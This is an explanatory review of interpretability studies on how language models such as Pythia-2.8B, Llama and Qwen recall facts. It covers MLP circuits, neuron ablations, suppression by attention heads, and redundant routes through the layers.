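*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to follow a fact through individual neurons. It studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football, using about 1,500 athletes, and reduced the circuit to five MLPs in layers 2 to 6 (counting from 0). The input to these MLPs is the sum of a vector for the surname and a vector for the first name, which attention heads in layers 0 and 1 move from the previous token. A linear readout of the result gives the sport. The reduced model was right for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set, without separate training for this task.

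The simplest hypothesis is that each important neuron combines the first name and surname by itself and outputs all the facts the model has stored about that athlete. If so, the five MLPs would work in parallel, without using each other's output. To test this, the Google DeepMind researchers cut the path between each pair of MLPs by replacing the earlier MLP's output with its average, but only in the input to the later MLP. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the earlier MLP was in layer 2.

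The MLPs therefore seem to work in steps, but the researchers note another possible explanation. MLP 2 might do something trivial, such as always doubling the surname's vector. Later MLPs would have adapted to the doubled vector during training, so replacing MLP 2's output with an average would impair them even though MLP 2 had computed nothing about the athlete.

A different experiment is less open to this objection. It measures how far a neuron responds to a combination of names, beyond its response to each name separately:

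**excess = (Michael Jordan) − (Michael Smith) − (Keith Jordan) + (Keith Smith)**

Each term is the neuron's activation on that name. If the first name and surname each add a fixed amount, the excess is zero. If the neuron activates only on Michael Jordan, with an activation of 1, the excess is 1. Among neurons that directly affect the extraction of the sport, the median neuron's own activation function produced only about 23% of its excess. The rest was already in its input, so earlier MLPs must have combined the names. This measure can't show how they passed the result on, because the inhibitory and excitatory circuits from the crossed-names example would give the basketball neuron the same excess.

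The researchers also found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall. They ablated every neuron in the five MLPs, one at a time, at the token "Jordan", and measured the effect on each fact. If the same neurons retrieved every fact about him, a neuron that mattered for one fact should have mattered for the others. The correlations between effects on different facts were very low, except for a moderate correlation between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

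This is evidence against a single "Michael Jordan" neuron that controls all recall about him, whether by exciting neurons for his attributes or by inhibiting neurons for other people's. The experiment removed only one neuron at a time, so it doesn't rule out a group of such neurons that compensate when one is removed. The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B seem closer to a single controlling neuron.

A more elaborate hypothesis, called hash and lookup, divides recall into two stages. Early MLPs give each full name its own code, and the codes of similar names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith", have little in common. Later MLPs look up the attributes for each code. In its strict form, the hypothesis predicts that nothing about the person's sport is readable until the lookup starts, and that the coding stage treats known and unknown names alike.

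Neither prediction held. A classifier trained on the residual stream improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer at naming the sport, with a larger gain between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also wrote longer vectors for known names than for unknown ones. However, the coding stage requires the MLPs' outputs to lose the simple additive structure of the two names, and they were 60–70% of the way there. The researchers favour a mixture of the two stages but think they mostly failed to explain how the MLPs retrieve the sport.

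### Dependence without a sign

If cutting the path from an earlier MLP to a later one lowers performance, the later MLP uses the earlier one's output. That output could either excite or inhibit the later neurons, and mean ablation can give identical results in both cases.

Suppose a later neuron, B, should have an activation of 1 on basketball players and 0 on other athletes, and that half of the athletes play basketball. MLP 2 could achieve this by exciting B on basketball players or by inhibiting it on the other athletes. Each pair of numbers in the table gives B's activation on basketball players, then on other athletes.

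| What MLP 2 contributes to B | B's other inputs | Normal run | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 on basketball players, 0 on others | 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| 0 on basketball players, −1 on others | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Mean ablation replaces the contribution to B with its average, which is +0.5 in the excitatory circuit and −0.5 in the inhibitory one. With B's other inputs added, the total is 0.5 in both circuits. The Google DeepMind researchers got similar results when they used MLP outputs from another athlete instead of the average, but that method can't distinguish the two circuits either, because replacing a basketball player's contribution with a non-basketball player's gives B an activation of 0 in both.

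Zero ablation would distinguish the excitatory circuit from the inhibitory one, because it would silence B in the first and activate B for everyone in the second. One would have to measure B's activation directly, since the model would lose the distinction between the two groups in either circuit.

### The baseball neuron

Although recall was spread over many neurons, neuron 6045 in layer 5 stood out. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it is more active on the baseball player about 89% of the time.

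The neuron also affects the answer. Mean ablation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and zero ablation raised it to 0.559. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so these figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 85%, 75% and 57%. Zero ablation may have a larger effect because the average activation still provides some support for baseball.

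This neuron partly strengthens information that is already there. Its input and output weights have a cosine of 0.456, about 23 standard deviations above the average of zero for random directions in Pythia's 2,560-dimensional stream, so it resembles the enrichment neurons found in other models. But when the researchers removed the directions associated with boosting baseball from its input weights, it could still pick out baseball players 83% of the time, so it also responds to other information about the athlete. On ordinary text, it also activates on some unrelated words, such as "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links".

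The neuron raises the score of "baseball" and lowers the score of "football". It does this through head 20 in layer 16, which copies some of the neuron's output from the athlete's name to the end of the prompt. Lowering the score of "football" in this way is output suppression, not inhibition.

The baseball neuron might also inhibit football-related neurons in layer 6 or later, but the published measurements don't include those neurons' activations. Zeroing the baseball neuron on baseball players' names and recording the football-related neurons would settle the question for this one case. This would be a natural first experiment because the baseball neuron's effects are already well documented.

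### How far addition explains recall

*Summing Up the Facts* gives a simpler explanation of why so many components take part in recall. It finds that the correct answer ranks first because several kinds of component each add to its score. The paper analyses the same model, Pythia-2.8B, at the last token of 106 prompts about ten relations, such as the sport an athlete plays or the country a landmark is in.

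Some attention heads attend to the subject and boost its attributes, including ones irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one head boosts "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about which country he is from. Other heads attend to the relation and boost all answers of the right type, such as all sports. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the last token mostly boost answers of the right type.

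The model can favor the correct answer without suppressing the others. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "basketball", "NBA" and "USA", and the relation heads add 2 to the scores of "basketball", "tennis" and "golf". Then "basketball" gets 4 and each of the others gets 2, with nothing subtracted. Real outputs look similar. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model ranks Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. If later components had removed every attribute that didn't fit the question, Rome should not still be near the top.

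Subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score relative to the average token, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. The heads are spread over many layers, and those examined in detail include heads in layers 13 and 26. The addition of these contributions can therefore explain why extraction at the end of the prompt happens in more than one layer.

These percentages are weak evidence of how common suppression is, however, because the calculation left out several components that lowered the correct answer's score. The ablations are similarly limited because they could not disinhibit other components. To avoid self-repair, the researchers removed each group's direct contribution to the token scores while the rest of the model continued to receive its output. On the sports prompts, this raised the loss by 17% for subject heads, 254% for relation heads, 346% for mixed heads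 and 483% for MLPs. Removing components that boost all sports can raise the loss this much because it lets answers that aren't sports compete.

Addition also doesn't explain the spread over MLPs 2 to 6 at the athlete's name. If each MLP had only added its own share, cutting the paths between them would have made no difference. These MLPs must therefore use each other's outputs, unless the drop came entirely from fixed transformations such as doubling a vector.

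### Several layers and more than one route

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers have to process an entity's name before a model can recall a fact about it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

The first of the method's two stages copies the name's vector from one layer into all later layers, so that the model does no further processing at that position. The earliest layer whose copied vector still leads the model to output "German" marks the point where the name's representation is sufficient for that answer. This layer averaged 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen.

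They then look for layers that can be skipped before that point. They start with Merkel's initial vector and feed it directly into as late a layer as possible. In the skipped layers, they insert the activations from the same question about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", the skip is valid, and the search continues from there until the representation is sufficient.

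On average, Llama needed about five layers and Qwen about seven. The route skipped at least one layer in 33.1% of Llama's cases and 78.6% of Qwen's. Some layers in the enrichment stage are therefore unnecessary for recalling a given fact, but one layer is rarely enough. These results are consistent with a lookup that takes several steps, and they extend the evidence beyond athletes and sports.

Hochman and colleagues then continued the search past the point where the representation is normally sufficient, and found a different route for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These routes were longer and ended much deeper, on average at layer 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. Later layers can evidently compute an attribute that early layers normally supply.

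That result fits three explanations, because the experiment measured only the answer. Early neurons may normally inhibit later ones with the same function. The later neurons may instead be active all the time, adding an attribute that is already present. Or they may respond to the raw name vector, which they do not normally receive in this form. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses these deeper routes in an ordinary run.

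The location of the alternative routes also depends on the intervention, so layer 14 should not be read as the location of Llama's backup. When the skipped layers held a copy of Merkel's most recent vector instead of Bill Gates's activations, the routes were about as long but ended at layer 17.7 in Llama and 20.9 in Qwen. The researchers suspect that the conflicting information about Gates makes the model compute the right attribute sooner.

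They also tested whether recall requires one kind of recognition. They inserted the name's vector into an unrelated prompt designed to make the model write out the entity's full name. This worked at some point along only 12.9% of the normal routes in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The models can therefore recall a fact without first forming a representation from which this method can recover the name. The models may still have recognised the entity in another form, such as the activity of a few neurons.

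### Attention heads that lower a candidate answer

Suppression is easiest to find when two answers compete. In prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", the model can copy "Indonesian" from the prompt or recall "English" from its training. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues studied such conflicts in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B and identified a few attention heads that favour the true answer. When they multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by the right factor, the share of true answers rose to about 50% in both models.

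These heads work by lowering the score of the false word, not by helping the model recall the truth. Suppose "Indonesian" has a score of 10 and "English" has 8, and one of these heads contributes −0.5 to "Indonesian". Multiplying the head's attention by 5 changes that contribution to −2.5, which lowers "Indonesian" to 8 and produces a tie. A larger multiplier puts "Indonesian" below "English", whose score stays at 8.

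Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced most of these results and tested whether the heads suppress false statements in particular or copying in general. Strengthening the heads could also inhibit correct facts that appeared in the prompt, as expected if they suppress copying in general. One of the two GPT-2 heads they focused on, head 7 in layer 10, is the copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues had described.

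This result also explains why strengthening such heads has limited value. In GPT-2, the share of true answers rose with the multiplier and then fell, as the model began to produce words that were neither the true answer nor the false one. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, an earlier study of capital cities by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, strengthened heads that favour the stored answer in Pythia-1.4B, and the share of true answers never exceeded 20%. Campregher and colleagues also found that the heads' effects vary between subject areas, more so in the larger of their two models.

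All of these effects are output suppression. The experiments measured the scores of two candidate words at the end of the prompt, where attention heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 act almost directly on the output. They provide no evidence that the neurons that supplied "English" or "Indonesian" became less active.

MLPs can also suppress part of what attention heads write. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied 225 prompts about capital cities in GPT-2 small. Head 8 in layer 9 brings the country's name to the end of the prompt. To see how the MLP in the same layer responds, the researchers approximated its output as a weighted sum of each head's output and the incoming residual stream, plus a fixed vector.

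The weight for head 8 was 0.08, so the MLP left its output almost unchanged. The weight for head 11 was −0.64, so the MLP cancelled nearly two thirds of that head's output. This erasure makes the country's name stand out by removing other content. Because the weights come from fitting a formula, they describe how the outputs vary together but don't by themselves identify which neurons do the cancelling.

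Lv and colleagues found another case of output suppression in GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models, where the final layer suppresses the correct answer itself. Attention heads in that layer add frequent tokens to the residual stream, and the MLP pushes the stream towards an average token. They interpret this as protection against overconfidence, since confident wrong predictions incur a high loss during training.

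### Attention that weakens enrichment

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, come much closer to studying suppression of the MLPs involved in recall. They gave models that take both images and text a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the same entity, either naming it or showing a picture of it. They kept only cases in which the model could identify the picture and had learned the true answer.

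Models relied on the false statement more often when the question named the entity than when it showed a picture of it. The gap was largest for Gemma-3-12B on questions about which country a building is in, where it gave the stored answer 2% of the time for names and 83% for pictures. Several other types of question showed little or no gap.

To find the cause, the researchers measured how much more likely the stored answer was than the one in the context:

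**margin = log P(stored answer) − log P(answer in the context)**

Ablating five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the entity's tokens lowered this margin considerably for pictures but had much less effect for names. So when the prompt contained a false statement, the MLPs still supported the stored answer for pictures but seemed to contribute little for names.

They then blocked the entity's tokens from attending to the false statement, starting at the first layer and extending the block to later layers. For names, the margin moved strongly towards the stored answer. Most of this shift disappeared when they repeated the experiment but restored the MLP outputs at those tokens to their values from the run with intact attention. Blocking attention therefore changed the answer mainly by changing the MLPs' outputs. For pictures, both interventions had small effects.

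Paraselli and colleagues conclude that attention to the conflicting statement suppresses the later MLPs that would otherwise retrieve the stored fact. This suppression doesn't affect pictures because the model takes more layers to work out what they show, and enrichment has already happened by then. In support of this, inserting a picture's late-layer representation into the first layer lowered the share of stored answers to near the level for names, though the effect was weaker in Ministral-3-8B. Gemma-3-27B, which had little gap between names and pictures before the intervention, showed signs of suppression for both.

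Because the margin is a difference between two answers, it leaves some doubt about what happens inside the MLPs. In this invented example, the MLPs support only "Paris" when they can't receive the false statement, and the statement can cancel their effect on the margin in two ways.

| Case | MLP support for "Paris" | MLP support for "Tokyo" | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement blocked | 3 | 0 | +3 |
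| False statement visible, retrieval suppressed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False statement visible, "Tokyo" also amplified | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the last row, the MLPs have started to strengthen "Tokyo", which attention brought to the entity's position, but the neurons that support "Paris" are no less active. Suppression is the simpler explanation, because amplification would have to balance the stored answer almost exactly to make the MLPs look unimportant. Reporting the two probabilities separately would help distinguish suppression from amplification.

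Even if the MLPs support "Paris" less, the cause could be a lack of excitation. A head that attends to the false statement has less attention left for the other tokens of the name. If the MLPs need those tokens to recognise the entity, they may receive too little input. Blocking attention to the false statement would normally restore attention to those tokens.

The study is nevertheless the best evidence here that one part of a model reduces what later MLPs contribute to recall. Attention causes this reduction at the position where enrichment takes place. The study does not measure whether any particular neuron becomes less active, or whether other neurons help cause that.

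### Four explanations under ablation

The evidence so far suggests four reasons recall might involve many layers. Components might make independent contributions that add up to the answer, or each might perform one step of a lookup. Several might do the same job, so any one of them is enough. Or some might inhibit others, so a component's importance depends on which others are working.

Suppose A is an early component and B a later one, and "basketball" scores 4 points higher than "football" in the intact model. The table shows this lead after each ablation, with normalisation held fixed. Inhibition has two rows because A could suppress either a backup component that supports the right answer or a competing one that supports the wrong answer.

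| Explanation | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Cut only A's path to B | B's activation without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: A and B supply 2 each | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Unchanged |
| Multi-step lookup: A excites B, which supplies 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Falls |
| Redundancy: either A or B is enough | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | Unchanged |
| Inhibition of a backup: A supplies 4 and silences B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | Rises |
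| Inhibition of a rival: A silences B, which would add 4 to "football" | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Rises |

The redundancy row assumes that A and B write the same content and that whatever reads it needs only one copy. Without that limit, the effects of A and B would add up, as in the first row.

All three removals give the same results whether B is merely redundant or is a backup that A inhibits. Cutting the path from A to B can distinguish the two cases. If A inhibits B, the cut activates B while A is still working, and the lead grows to 8. But if the reader needs only one copy, the lead stays at 4 and the inhibition shows only in B's activation. The alternative routes in Llama and Qwen, however many there are, therefore can't establish whether the backups are redundant or inhibited.

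The path ablations in Pythia are more informative. They reduced performance, which fits a multi-step lookup or inhibition of a rival, but not pure addition or the release of an idle backup. A lookup is the simpler explanation, because the sport becomes easier to read from layer to layer and the baseball neuron partly strengthens information that is already present. If an earlier MLP inhibits a rival, removing its relevant output should make football-related neurons more active on baseball players.

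A real layer can also fit several rows at once. For example, MLP 2 might excite 50 neurons in MLP 5 that support basketball and inhibit 50 that support football. Removing MLP 2 could then leave the average activity of those 100 neurons unchanged, even though the activity of every neuron changed.
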